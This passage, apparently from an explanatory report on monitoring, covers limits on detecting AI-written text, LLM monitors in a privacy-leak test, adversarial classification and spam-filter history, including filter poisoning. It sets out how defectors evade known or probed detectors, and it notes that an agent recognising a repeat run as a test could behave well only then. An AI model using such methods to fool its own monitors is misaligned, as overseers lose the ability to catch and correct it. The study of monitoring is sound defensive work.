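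A single high-stakes act gives the monitor little evidence. If an employee is honest for ten years and then empties an account, his records from those years show honest behaviour because he was honest. Unless his preparations left traces, the monitor has to rely on the TV of one observation, and because the gain is large, the threshold *g*/*F* is probably high. The monitor can record that act in more detail, which never lowers TV but, as Schnell notes, does not have to raise it.

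### Where the dispute stands

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two 2023 results, since one is about what happens when the distributions move closer together and the other is about how much a detector can extract from the remaining difference when it has more evidence. Whether better models write more like humans is still an open question. Successful detectors are more informative about this than failed ones, because *t* − *f* never exceeds TV. A high *t* − *f* therefore proves that TV is high, whereas a failure may only mean that the detector is poor.

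The ordinary output of recent models still seems easy to distinguish from human writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple instruction, recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, also recognised 97% and flagged no human texts. TV for a single text in these collections must therefore be at least about 0.97. The three best models also named the right company for at least about 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would be impossible if all those models wrote exactly like people.

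Disguise makes single texts much harder to judge. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after "humanizer" tools rewrote them. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, also flagged between 38% and 80% of human abstracts that an AI had only lightly edited. Under a rule that allows light editing, *t* − *f* would be negative, and punishing flagged authors would penalize those who followed the rule more often than those who disguised AI-written abstracts. However, these figures describe particular detectors, and TV could be much higher than they suggest.

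*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) shows that text can evade one detector and still be easy for another to identify. Training language models to evade one popular detector lowered its AUROC from 65% to 35%. The AUROC of a detector that analyses writing style, and had 100 samples of the original models' output for comparison, fell only from 97% to 96%. The researchers then built a rewriting system that imitates individual human authors, and on single texts it evaded all the detectors they tried.

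Its advantage shrank when the detectors could consider several texts from the same source. Five texts were enough to detect it on blogs, but on Reddit comments it evaded detection for up to 50. Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging an author or account by several texts, and note that teachers and peer review organisers often already have them.

When a model imitates a particular person's style, its writing can still be told apart from human writing. In *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), a classifier did this with an AUROC of 0.95 for a Claude Opus model and 0.93 for GPT-5.5. Most of the difference for GPT-5.5 was in text length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.88 and would be easy to correct.

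Honest writers also differ from one another. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers. A monitor that has to be fair to every honest group is limited by the total variation distance between violators and the honest group most like them. That distance can be much smaller than the one between violators and honest people in general.

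By late 2026, Sadasivan and colleagues' mathematics still held, but better models had not made ordinary AI text undetectable. Their warning applies better to single texts that have been disguised, although even for these, the evidence mainly shows that existing detectors fail.

### Why monitors fall short of the limit

A monitor can also make mistakes that the evidence would have allowed it to avoid. Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy (BA) into three parts. Let TV<sub>H</sub> be the largest *t* − *f* that any detector could achieve using only what this monitor knows. Then

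$$1-\mathrm{BA}=\underbrace{\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_H}{2}}_{\text{knowledge}}+\underbrace{\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}_H}{2}-\mathrm{BA}}_{\text{utilisation}}.$$

The irreducible part of the monitor's error is due to the evidence. The knowledge part arises because the monitor lacks facts it needs to interpret the evidence. The utilisation part consists of mistakes the monitor makes even though it has both the evidence and those facts.

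Xu's privacy test was designed to separate these parts. Nine language models acted as monitors, judging whether a personal detail belonged to another customer. Each field, such as a delivery address, had four plausible values. When the customer's own value and the leaked one were a random pair from these four, a leak looked identical to a correct answer. When the leaked value came from another field, anyone could in principle spot it. In a control version, leaks favoured one of the plausible values, but the monitors had no way of knowing which.

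| Leaked value | TV | TV<sub>H</sub> | Average score | Source of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As plausible as the correct one | 0 | 0 | about 50% | Irreducible |
| One value known only to the experimenter | 1 | 0 | 49.8% | Knowledge |
| Wrong type for the field | 1 | 1 | 60.9% | Utilisation |

The 20-line program scored perfectly on the wrong-type leaks, so the models could have avoided all of their errors on them. Individual models fell 30 to 49 points short of that score. Telling seven of them to check the type of value cut their average shortfall by 61%, to 16.2 points. The instruction made no difference when TV was 0, as the limit requires.

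The instruction raised *t* − *f*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, from 0.18 to 0.68. For a gain of 10 and a sanction of 100, that increase would cut the audit rate needed for deterrence from 56% to 15%.

Xu concludes that a lack of capability does not explain most of the shortfall, but lists it as a possible cause of the remaining 16.2 points. The rank correlation between capability and shortfall was only 0.15, but the experiment used nine older models, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The models also had to give their verdict in at most 40 tokens (pieces of words), which left little room for reasoning. A more capable model might think of the check without being told, in which case needing the instruction would itself reflect a lack of capability. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models.

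Desai and colleagues found that, across 61 models, accuracy at telling human from AI prose and ideas correlated at 0.94 with general capability. GPT-4o, which Xu also tested, scored 55% on prose, barely better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% on the same documents. Since the evidence was identical, the difference must lie in knowledge and utilisation. One likely reason Xu's result differs is that the privacy check can be stated in one sentence, whereas recognising AI prose requires weighing many weak clues.

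### What a second run adds

When the total variation distance is 0, the monitor needs a different kind of observation. In the privacy test, it can change the other customer's data and then repeat the customer's request. If the answer changes, it depended on data the agent should not have used.

Xu compared real second runs with imagined ones and tested whether the models needed an explicit rule for comparing the answers. In a further version, Xu gave six models the correct value from the customer's file.

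| What the monitor had | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help, because the models mostly repeated the value they had just seen. Their prediction matched the real second answer 1.2% of the time, while picking one of the four values at random would have matched 25%. A real second run contains information that the models cannot get by reasoning about the first, but they used it well only when they had a rule.

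When the system reworded its answers each time and the monitor compared only the requested detail, balanced accuracy rose from 88.4% with two runs to 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

The results still depend on which parts of the replies the monitor compares. Comparing only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because the wording varied for reasons unrelated to leaks. For leaks outside the requested detail, *t* − *f* was therefore only about 0.15. The method also worked unevenly when used to detect whether a model merely agrees with the user's stated opinion. Two runs and a rule scored 83.9% on average, but scores for individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. An agent that recognises the second run as a test could also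 behave well during it.

A stronger monitor can correct utilisation errors, and sometimes a better instruction to the existing monitor can too. Greater general ability does not always correct knowledge errors. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the exact model behind about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. To identify those, it needed examples of the models' writing. Irreducible errors remain however capable and well informed the monitor is. A capable defector can increase them by imitating honest behaviour more closely, and once this brings TV below *g*/*F*, a better monitor looking at the same evidence will not deter it.

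## How defectors adapt to a known detector

Total variation distance limits how well the best possible detector can perform, but a defector only has to get past the detector in use. A defector who knows how it works can change only the few behaviours that trigger a flag. Researchers call this contest adversarial classification. Its outcome depends largely on how much the defector loses by making these changes and whether the monitor can anticipate them.

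### The cheapest useful alteration

Dalvi and colleagues describe each case by the features a monitor can observe, such as the words in an email. Each change to a feature reduces the defector's utility, so he looks for the set of changes that turns a flag into a pass with the smallest loss. He makes them only if passing is worth more to him than that loss. The model assumes that honest agents never alter anything.

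Suppose a detector adds up points and flags any case that scores above 3. Feature A adds 4 points and feature B adds 2. Feature C, which is common in honest cases, subtracts 3. A defector's violation has A and B but not C, and avoiding a flag is worth 4 to him.

| Change | Cost | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | Flag |
| Remove B | 3 | 4 | Flag |
| Add C | 2 | 3 | Pass |
| Remove B and add C | 5 | 1 | Pass |
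| Remove A | 8 | 2 | Pass |

He adds C, which leaves him 2 better off. Removing A would also work, but he would lose more than he gained, because A makes the violation profitable.

The monitor can work this out too. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a violation originally looks like *x*, and *d*(*x*) is what the defector turns *x* into, then violations will look like *y* with probability

$$Q'(y)=\sum_{x:\,d(x)=y}Q(x).$$

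Suppose 60 violations and 3 honest cases have features A and B but not C, and 9 honest cases have all three. The original detector flags the first group and passes the second, so defectors can evade it by adding C. A monitor that anticipates this change flags every case with all three features, unless a false flag does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a miss (60 violations divided by 9 honest cases). It can also stop flagging cases with only A and B, because only the 3 honest cases will remain in that group.

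Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their standard filter adds up the evidence from individual words, much like the points in the example. The spammer gained 20 units for a message that passed the filter and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. In another version, the spammer lost 0.1 for each character added.

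| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the standard filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding at most about 20 words got every spam message past the standard filter. A filter designed to anticipate such evasion recovered almost completely from added words and wrongly flagged no good messages, compared with two for the standard filter. It recovered less well from synonym substitutions.

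These results are close to a best case for the monitor, because the researchers gave the filter the spammer's exact costs and strategy, and their spammer assumed that nobody would anticipate him. Computing time did not hold the spammer back, since finding the best changes took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average in two of the three versions.

### Learning a detector from its verdicts

Few defectors know exactly how a detector scores each feature. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much a defector could learn by submitting cases and observing the verdicts. They studied linear detectors, which add up weighted features, and gave the defector one case that the detector flags and one that it passes.

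If the features can take any numerical value, a defector can use a polynomial number of queries (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem) to get as close as he likes to the alteration that evades the detector and hinders him least. If the features are only present or absent and every change hinders him equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an alteration that evades the detector with at most twice as many changes as necessary. He can therefore evade the detector without reconstructing it, even when it is intractable to find out whether a particular feature matters at all.

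Lowd and Meek tested their search for disguises on two spam filters that had learned from 500,000 Hotmail messages and used almost 290,000 features. Their simulated spammer knew only a list of between 1,000 and 23,000 English words. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other in which the search could not start. But Lowd and Meek designed their search to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer queries.

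Even 9,000 queries would be too many for an agent who risks a sanction with each one. If a monitor flagged 1% of them and each flag carried a penalty of 100, the agent would lose 9,000 before learning enough to evade detection. With a gain of 10 per violation, he would need 900 undetected violations to recover the loss. Learning by trial is therefore a danger mainly where defectors can see the monitor's verdicts without facing the penalty.

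Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, extended the result beyond linear detectors. They proved that if a monitor can efficiently learn a detector from examples, a defector who observes enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn it too. His task is easier in one respect, because the verdicts follow the detector's rule exactly, while the monitor may have had to learn from cases that no available rule fits perfectly. The proof assumes that the defector knows the detector's general type. It also covers his accuracy only on ordinary cases, so he may be less accurate on the unusual ones he might want to construct.

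Keeping a detector secret delays evasion as long as defectors have trouble obtaining its verdicts. The delay may last longer if the detector keeps changing, but Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to defeat one version of a filter helps against the next.

### Retraining or choosing in advance

In the points example, the monitor responded to the disguise by flagging cases with all three features and passing those with only A and B. The defector can now leave out C and pass without giving anything up. Once the monitor retrains on these new violations, it returns to the original detector, and the defector adds C again.

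When Dalvi and colleagues repeated their game over many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. Spammers added the words that looked most innocent, so the next filter treated those words as suspicious. The spammers then dropped them, which made them look innocent again.

A monitor can stop the cycle by choosing a detector based on how the defector will respond to it. In the example, the monitor could flag A and B together whether or not C is present, and continue to flag A alone. Any successful disguise would then reduce the defector's payoff by at least 5, while passing would add only 4, so the defector would leave the violation undisguised and the monitor would catch it. The monitor would raise 9 more false flags than with the original detector. It would also have to keep flagging cases with all three features, even though these would no longer contain violations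 and flagging them would look like a mistake.

Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The email provider leads by choosing a filter, and the spammer writes his messages with that filter in mind. It is usually pessimistic to assume that the follower knows the detector completely, since email providers and card companies do not publish full descriptions of their defences.

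Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, give a practical reason for choosing in advance. Spammers evade a new filter quickly, while retraining is slow and expensive because people have to label many new examples. Retraining also gives defectors a chance to corrupt the training data.

However, the performance of a detector chosen in advance depends on how accurately the monitor estimates the cost of each disguise. Earlier models assigned a cost to every feature the defector changed. Li and Vorobeychik pointed out that he can often replace a feature with another that serves him equally well, for example by using a synonym or altering a letter in a word. Suppose the defector in the example finds a substitute for B that the detector does not measure, so that removing B costs 1 instead of 3. Removing B and adding C then costs 3 in total, and he gets past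 the detector that had stopped him.

In their tests on several collections, including emails from the energy company Enron, such substitutions made evasion considerably easier, and more so when each word had more substitutes. Filters that used few features were especially easy to evade. Designers normally leave out weak features to keep a filter from learning accidental patterns, but when the researchers simulated evasion, filters worked best with more features than ordinary testing had suggested. They proposed treating each group of interchangeable words as a single feature, though this covers only substitutes identified in advance.

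### Random detectors

A monitor can also keep several detectors and choose one at random for each case. Vorobeychik and Li analysed a choice between two. Let the worse detector have error rate ε₁ and the better one ε₂, let Δ be the share of cases on which they disagree, and let *p* be the probability of using the worse one. A defector who imitates the monitor with a single rule will then be wrong at least Δ·min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of the time. If the monitor gives weight β to confusing him and 1 − β to its own accuracy, it maximises

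$$\beta\Delta\min(p,1-p)-(1-\beta)\bigl[p\,\varepsilon_1+(1-p)\,\varepsilon_2\bigr].$$

As *p* rises from 0 to ½, the first term grows at a rate of βΔ and the loss of accuracy at a rate of (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂). Above ½, raising *p* makes both terms worse. The monitor should therefore use both detectors equally often (*p* = ½) if βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂), and never use the worse one (*p* = 0) if βΔ is smaller. With error rates of 6% and 4% and disagreement on 8% of cases, it should randomise if β is above 0.2.

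Vorobeychik and Li then replaced the weight β with models of actual attacks. In a targeted attack, the defector builds one case to get past a particular detector. The monitor should then choose between the two detectors with equal probability, whatever their error rates, but this helps little if both are accurate. The tailored case also gets past the other detector whenever the two agree, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 96% in the example. Accurate detectors rarely disagree, because their disagreement rate Δ is at most the sum of their error rates. In experiments with spam filters, randomising made the monitor harder to imitate, but the advantage faded as the filters learned from more data and became more alike.

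Other attacks are indiscriminate and affect a broad range of cases at once. If the defector attacks whichever detector lets him do the most damage, the simplest version of the model favours always using the more accurate one. If he attacks the one that best matches the monitor's observed verdicts, the monitor should randomise equally only when

$$\frac{2(f_2-f_1)}{1-f_1}>\frac{\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2}{1-\varepsilon_2},$$

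where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of cases affected by an attack on the worse and the better detector. Vorobeychik and Li expect these shares to be about equal in practice, which would rule out randomising. With the error rates in the example, though, a small difference is enough to reverse that advice. If *f*₁ is 20%, the monitor should randomise as soon as *f*₂ exceeds about 20.8%.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the monitor choose among all possible detectors instead of two given ones. The attacker picks a pattern of behaviour that earns him a reward *r*, and he loses *F* if the monitor flags him. The monitor wants to reduce his payoff but loses *h* whenever it flags an honest agent. In equilibrium, the monitor needs only detectors that flag every pattern whose reward exceeds some threshold, and in most cases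 it picks the threshold at random.

Suppose that one agent in five is an attacker, that *F* and *h* are both 10, and that there are four patterns.

| Reward to an attacker | Share of honest agents | Share of attackers | Chance of a flag | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2 |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| 6 | 6% | 24% | 40% | 2 |
| 8 | 4% | 16% | 60% | 2 |

The chance of a flag rises just fast enough to cancel the higher reward, by (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*F* between neighbouring reward levels. The attacker has no reason to prefer any pattern, and he earns 2 on average instead of the 8 he could take without a detector. Among the three more rewarding patterns, he copies the proportions of honest behaviour, which are 10 to 6 to 4. If he used one of them more than that, the monitor would gain by always flagging it. In general, if π is the share of attackers among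 all agents, his probability of choosing such a pattern is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{h}{F}\cdot(\text{its share among honest agents}).$$

The monitor could publish the probabilities in this table without helping the attacker. Only the random draw for each case has to stay secret, as with a private audit schedule. The model's main weakness is its assumption that an attacker keeps his reward even when flagged. This holds for a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it, but not for a blocked spam message, which earns nothing. The model also assumes that the penalty for being flagged is the same whatever the attacker did, whereas tax fines usually depend on the amount evaded.

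### When a detector encourages what it targets

People can edit AI-written text before submitting it to schools and conferences that try to discourage it. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models how such users respond to a detector. Each user decides how much of a text to leave to a language model and how much to edit the result. The detector measures one attribute, such as the frequency of stock phrases, and flags any text above a threshold that the users know.

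A student's own essay might contain one stock phrase, while the AI's version contains three. Each phrase lowers an essay's quality by 2 points, but the AI's arguments are 3 points better. If the detector flags any essay with a stock phrase and the penalty is severe, the student has to remove every stock phrase from whichever essay they submit. Going through an essay takes a lot of effort even if it has only one, so cleaning up the AI's version takes only a little more effort than cleaning up the student's own.

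| | Writes the essay himself | Uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 0 | 3 |
| Quality lost to stock phrases | 2 | 6 |
| **Total without a detector** | **−2** | **−3** |
| Effort of removing the phrases | 5 | 6.5 |
| **Total with a detector** | **−5** | **−3.5** |

The student writes the essay himself when there is no detector, but uses the AI when there is one. A larger penalty would not change this, because the detector passes the edited essay whether he or the AI wrote it. Both *t* and *f* are then zero, so the sanction applies to neither honest nor dishonest work.

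A detector can have this effect only if the extra effort of cleaning up the AI's text (1.5 in the example) is less than the extra quality its phrases had cost (4). Jagadeesan and colleagues identify three conditions, any one of which ensures that no user relies on AI more because of the detector:

- users cannot edit away the attribute that the detector measures;
- the attribute makes the text better, so that removing it lowers the quality;
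- removing a lot of the attribute in one go is no cheaper than removing it in two steps.

The researchers note that current detectors do not meet the first condition. A detector that looks for polished writing would meet the second, but users might then add spelling mistakes to get past it. Even where AI use does not rise, the work can get worse, for example if a student leaves out the AI's better arguments to avoid being flagged.

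These results describe what some users could do. The paper does not measure whether AI use rose anywhere, and it assumes that human and AI text are equally easy to edit. The model predicts that introducing a detector will not increase the detected attribute for any user and will reduce it for some. A school that counts stock phrases might therefore see them disappear while its students use AI as much as before, or more.

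Jagadeesan and colleagues examined the 100 words whose frequency in computer-science abstracts changed most in each of nine three-year periods. They found far more stylistic words that rose and then fell in use in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period. Authors may have learned to avoid words that sound like AI, but newer language models may also use those words less.

### Unequal pressure to adapt

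In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described the life-dinner principle, which applies to evolutionary arms races in which one side has much more to lose than the other. A fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses a meal and can still breed later, but a rabbit that fails to escape will never breed again. Natural selection therefore acts more strongly on the rabbit's ability to run than on the fox's.

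Dawkins and Krebs also considered how often the two sides meet. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, whereas many of a host's ancestors may never have had a cuckoo in their nest. The host is under less pressure to adapt because cuckoos are rare. A monitor that seldom encounters a violation is likewise under less pressure to adapt.

By the same reasoning, a heavy sanction gives defectors a stronger reason to improve than the monitor has, if a missed violation does the monitor little harm. But the comparison with evolution is imperfect, because a bank can plan ahead and rebuild its defences after a single large loss, and a defector who is permanently removed cannot learn from the sanction. The comparison may fit better when developers train an AI model against a monitor, since each caught attempt changes the model.

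The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, including the tawny-flanked prinia. Each female prinia lays eggs that look alike, but eggs vary greatly in colour and markings between females. This variation helps protect prinias because an egg that would pass in one nest can stand out in another. Each cuckoo finch lays only one type of egg and does not seem to choose nests where it matches.

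Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens tested this defence in Zambia by placing foreign eggs in prinia nests. They reported in 2010 that prinias were more likely to reject an egg the more it differed from their own in colour and in several aspects of its pattern. Real cuckoo finch eggs differed most from prinia eggs in these same features, so the hosts were using the most informative evidence available.

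In 2011 Spottiswoode and Stevens compared three host species and found that the more varied a species' eggs were, the less discerning it was about foreign ones. In a simulation based on the experiments, both defences protected the hosts about equally well. A better detector and more individual variation can therefore be alternatives. Neither defence had ended the race, however. The two researchers also examined eggs collected from one area over about 40 years and found that egg colours had become more varied in both the prinia and the cuckoo finch.

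Individual markings avoid the weakness that Vorobeychik and Li found in random detectors. Two accurate spam filters have to agree about most messages because they are looking for the same spam, but two accurate prinias can disagree about most eggs because each compares them with her own. The markings increase the total variation distance between genuine and foreign eggs within each nest, so even a fairly crude comparison can work. A monitor can use the same defence if honest agents have an individual mark that a defector cannot see or copy in time. The defence would fail against a parasite that could inspect the nest before laying a matching egg, and a capable defector with access to the monitor's records could do roughly that.

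### What disguise costs a defector

Disguising a violation takes effort and can also reduce the defector's gain, and greater skill may not prevent that reduction. Suppose a violation is worth 10 units to a defector, and a complete disguise takes effort equivalent to 6 units and forfeits 3 units of the gain. The defector keeps 1 unit. A more capable agent whose effort is equivalent to only 1 unit keeps 6. But if the disguise would forfeit the whole gain, even an agent who could produce it without effort would have no reason to use it.

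The monitor should therefore prefer features that a violation requires. Feature A in the points example was one, and the thresholds of Dritsoula and colleagues follow the same principle because they depend on how much an attacker would gain from a pattern. A detector that relies on incidental features, such as the presence of innocent words, lets a defector change those features without affecting his gain.

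An embezzler can vary the date, amount and description of a transfer, but the money has to reach an account he can use. Checking where the money goes therefore leaves him less room to adapt than checking how he describes the transfer. The check loses this advantage if he finds an accomplice whose ordinary-looking account he can use instead of his own.

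## Spam filters

A spammer can change the wording, format and origin of a message, but the message still has to reach people and persuade some of them to buy. Spam defences have targeted each of these steps, and later defences rely less on reading the message.

### From keywords to pooled reports

Early filters looked for words that seemed to occur only in spam. Such words also turn up in ordinary mail, and spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recounts. Graham spent about six months writing rules for his own mail (*A Plan for Spam*, 2002). A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail.

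He then let a program count words instead. From about 4,000 spam and 4,000 good messages, it estimated how likely a message containing a given word was to be spam. The figure was 0.97 for "sex" and 0.99 for "sexy". If we treat the two words as independent evidence, and spam and good mail as equally common to begin with, the probability that a message containing both is spam is

$$\frac{0.97\times0.99}{0.97\times0.99+0.03\times0.01}\approx0.9997.$$

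For each message, the program combined the 15 word probabilities furthest from 0.5, including those for words that suggested the message was legitimate. Graham reported that it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no good ones, though he tested it only on his own mail. Graham notes in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that two groups had already presented such filters in 1998, but the more effective one caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives.

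Word statistics made retraining almost automatic. Once a few users had marked messages containing "V1agra" as spam, the odd spelling became stronger evidence than the correct one, because honest people never use it. Each user's filter also learned from that user's own mail. Graham often received messages about the programming language Lisp, so his filter counted the word "Lisp" as strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Such words differ from one person to the next, as egg markings differ from one prinia to the next, so a spammer cannot easily copy them all.

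Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words, the tactic that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. According to a history of the spam race on the website 150sec, the developer of one filter showed in 2004 that padding succeeded only 0.04% of the time if the sender got no feedback. Spammers then got feedback by including images that loaded from their server when the recipient opened the message. This feedback cut the number of added words they needed from hundreds to fewer than thirty. Email programs stopped loading such images automatically, which is why many still ask before loading them.

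Other filters checked the sender instead of the text. Mail servers began rejecting messages from internet addresses on shared blacklists of known spam sources. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) explains that this forced spammers to send through other people's computers, so they built large networks of infected machines called botnets. Blacklists soon included many of these machines too. Of 40,864 computers in one botnet that reported on their deliveries during a set of campaigns in 2008, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist, and most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders. But the botnet was infecting an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day.

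Large email providers now combine evidence about text and senders in filters that learn from all their users' reports. A report from one user can protect millions of others within minutes, and tricks that a single person might see once a year become common enough to learn from. But a shared filter loses some of the variation between users that made Graham's approach hard to defeat, so a spammer with a test account can learn more about everyone else's filter.

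### Poisoning the training data

Spammers can influence a filter that learns from incoming mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter based on word statistics, with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker fills these messages with ordinary words, so the retrained filter becomes more likely to mark good mail containing those words as spam.

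When attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. The attack raises the false-positive rate *f* and barely changes the true-positive rate *t*. A user who keeps losing good mail will probably turn the filter off, and then all the spam gets through.

The 1% figure understates the attacker's contribution because his messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail combined. A check on message length would detect this, but the researchers expected that attackers could adapt to such checks.

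Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that measures each message's effect before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message and counted the mistakes each made on known mail. In a preliminary test, the defence identified every attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against a narrower attack designed to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets. Testing on known mail doesn't reveal this damage because it affects a message that hasn't arrived yet.

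A second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to the new scores. The filter then never classified good mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages came from the attacker.

Pooling training data dilutes an attacker's messages. An attacker needs about 100 messages to make up 1% of a training set of 10,000, but a million to make up 1% of a set of 100 million. A botnet can easily send a million messages, so a large provider also has to consider how far to trust each source of training data.

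### What a spammer earns

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm to measure how often spam leads to a sale. They altered some of the spam it was already sending so that the links led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy and showed an error message at the checkout.

| Stage | Number | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the botnet tried to send | 347.6 million | 1,000,000 |
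| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 238,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 30 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.08 |

The 28 purchases over 26 days would have brought in $2,731.88. A spammer who advertises for someone else's pharmacy typically keeps about half the revenue, which here would have been $3.93 per million messages. Hiring someone to send the spam cost a little under $80 per million at the time, about 20 times as much. Storm's operators continued anyway, so they were probably selling for themselves and using their own botnet, which made each additional message almost free. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted only about 1.5% of the botnet's activity and that the whole campaign was earning around $7,000 a day.

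These figures show how a filter can win without catching everything. Let *q* be the share of messages that get past filters, *s* the number of sales per message that gets through, *m* the spammer's income per sale and *c* his cost of sending one message. Spam is profitable only if

$$q\,s\,m>c.$$

Suppose a spammer spends $3 to send a million messages and earns $3.93 from them. If filters improve from blocking 99% of his spam to blocking 99.5%, half as many messages get through. He loses half his customers, his income falls to $1.96 per million messages, and he no longer covers his costs. Sending more messages would only increase his loss.

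The result is less clear for a botnet owner, whose costs are mostly fixed. He will send as much spam as he can, so to stop him, filters have to reduce his total income below the cost of running the botnet. Kanich and colleagues thought that profit margins might be thin enough to make spammers vulnerable to new defences. They warned against applying their figures to other campaigns. With only 28 purchases, chance alone could easily change the result by a fifth.

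Graham predicted in 2002 that good filters would drive spammers out of business. Filters did reduce what each message earned, but botnets also made messages much cheaper to send. Providers can also raise spammers' costs. Google (2015) studied what criminals needed to register accounts in bulk and reported making its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. If accounts were a spammer's only expense, a 40% increase would hurt him as much as a filter that let through 29% less of his spam.

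### Cutting off the payments

Spammers who sell goods also need a bank that accepts card payments. Researchers ordered products advertised in spam and found that the 76 payments they could trace had gone through only 13 banks. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of product spam.

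Banks are much harder to replace than the other things a spammer needs. He can register a new web address in minutes, often for less than a dollar, but a new merchant account takes days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accept spammers as customers. Banks also commonly withhold 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) points out that a merchant who loses his account can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue, whereas a blocked message costs him little.

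Detection is also easier at the payment stage. Anyone who buys the product can find out which bank receives the payment, and the seller cannot hide this without giving up the sale. From late 2010, brand owners agreed on a faster complaints procedure with the card networks. They made test purchases and reported the sellers, and the networks required the banks to act. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required banks taking on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

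McCoy and colleagues spent two years following 40 programmes that pay spammers for sales. They report that a focused campaign by brand owners led to the "decimation" of credit card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against pharmacies had smaller effects, although some programmes closed, others turned to riskier payment methods, and fewer customers completed their orders. The surviving merchants developed countermeasures. They already screened orders for stolen cards, and a merchant who can recognise a test buyer can refuse the sale.

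Pressure on card payments does not stop messages that steal passwords or install malware, because the victims never pay by card. Storm sent large campaigns of such messages to infect more computers. Closing merchant accounts could therefore cause displacement, in which violations move to a less guarded route. Virus Bulletin warned in 2011 that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

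### Proving who sent a message

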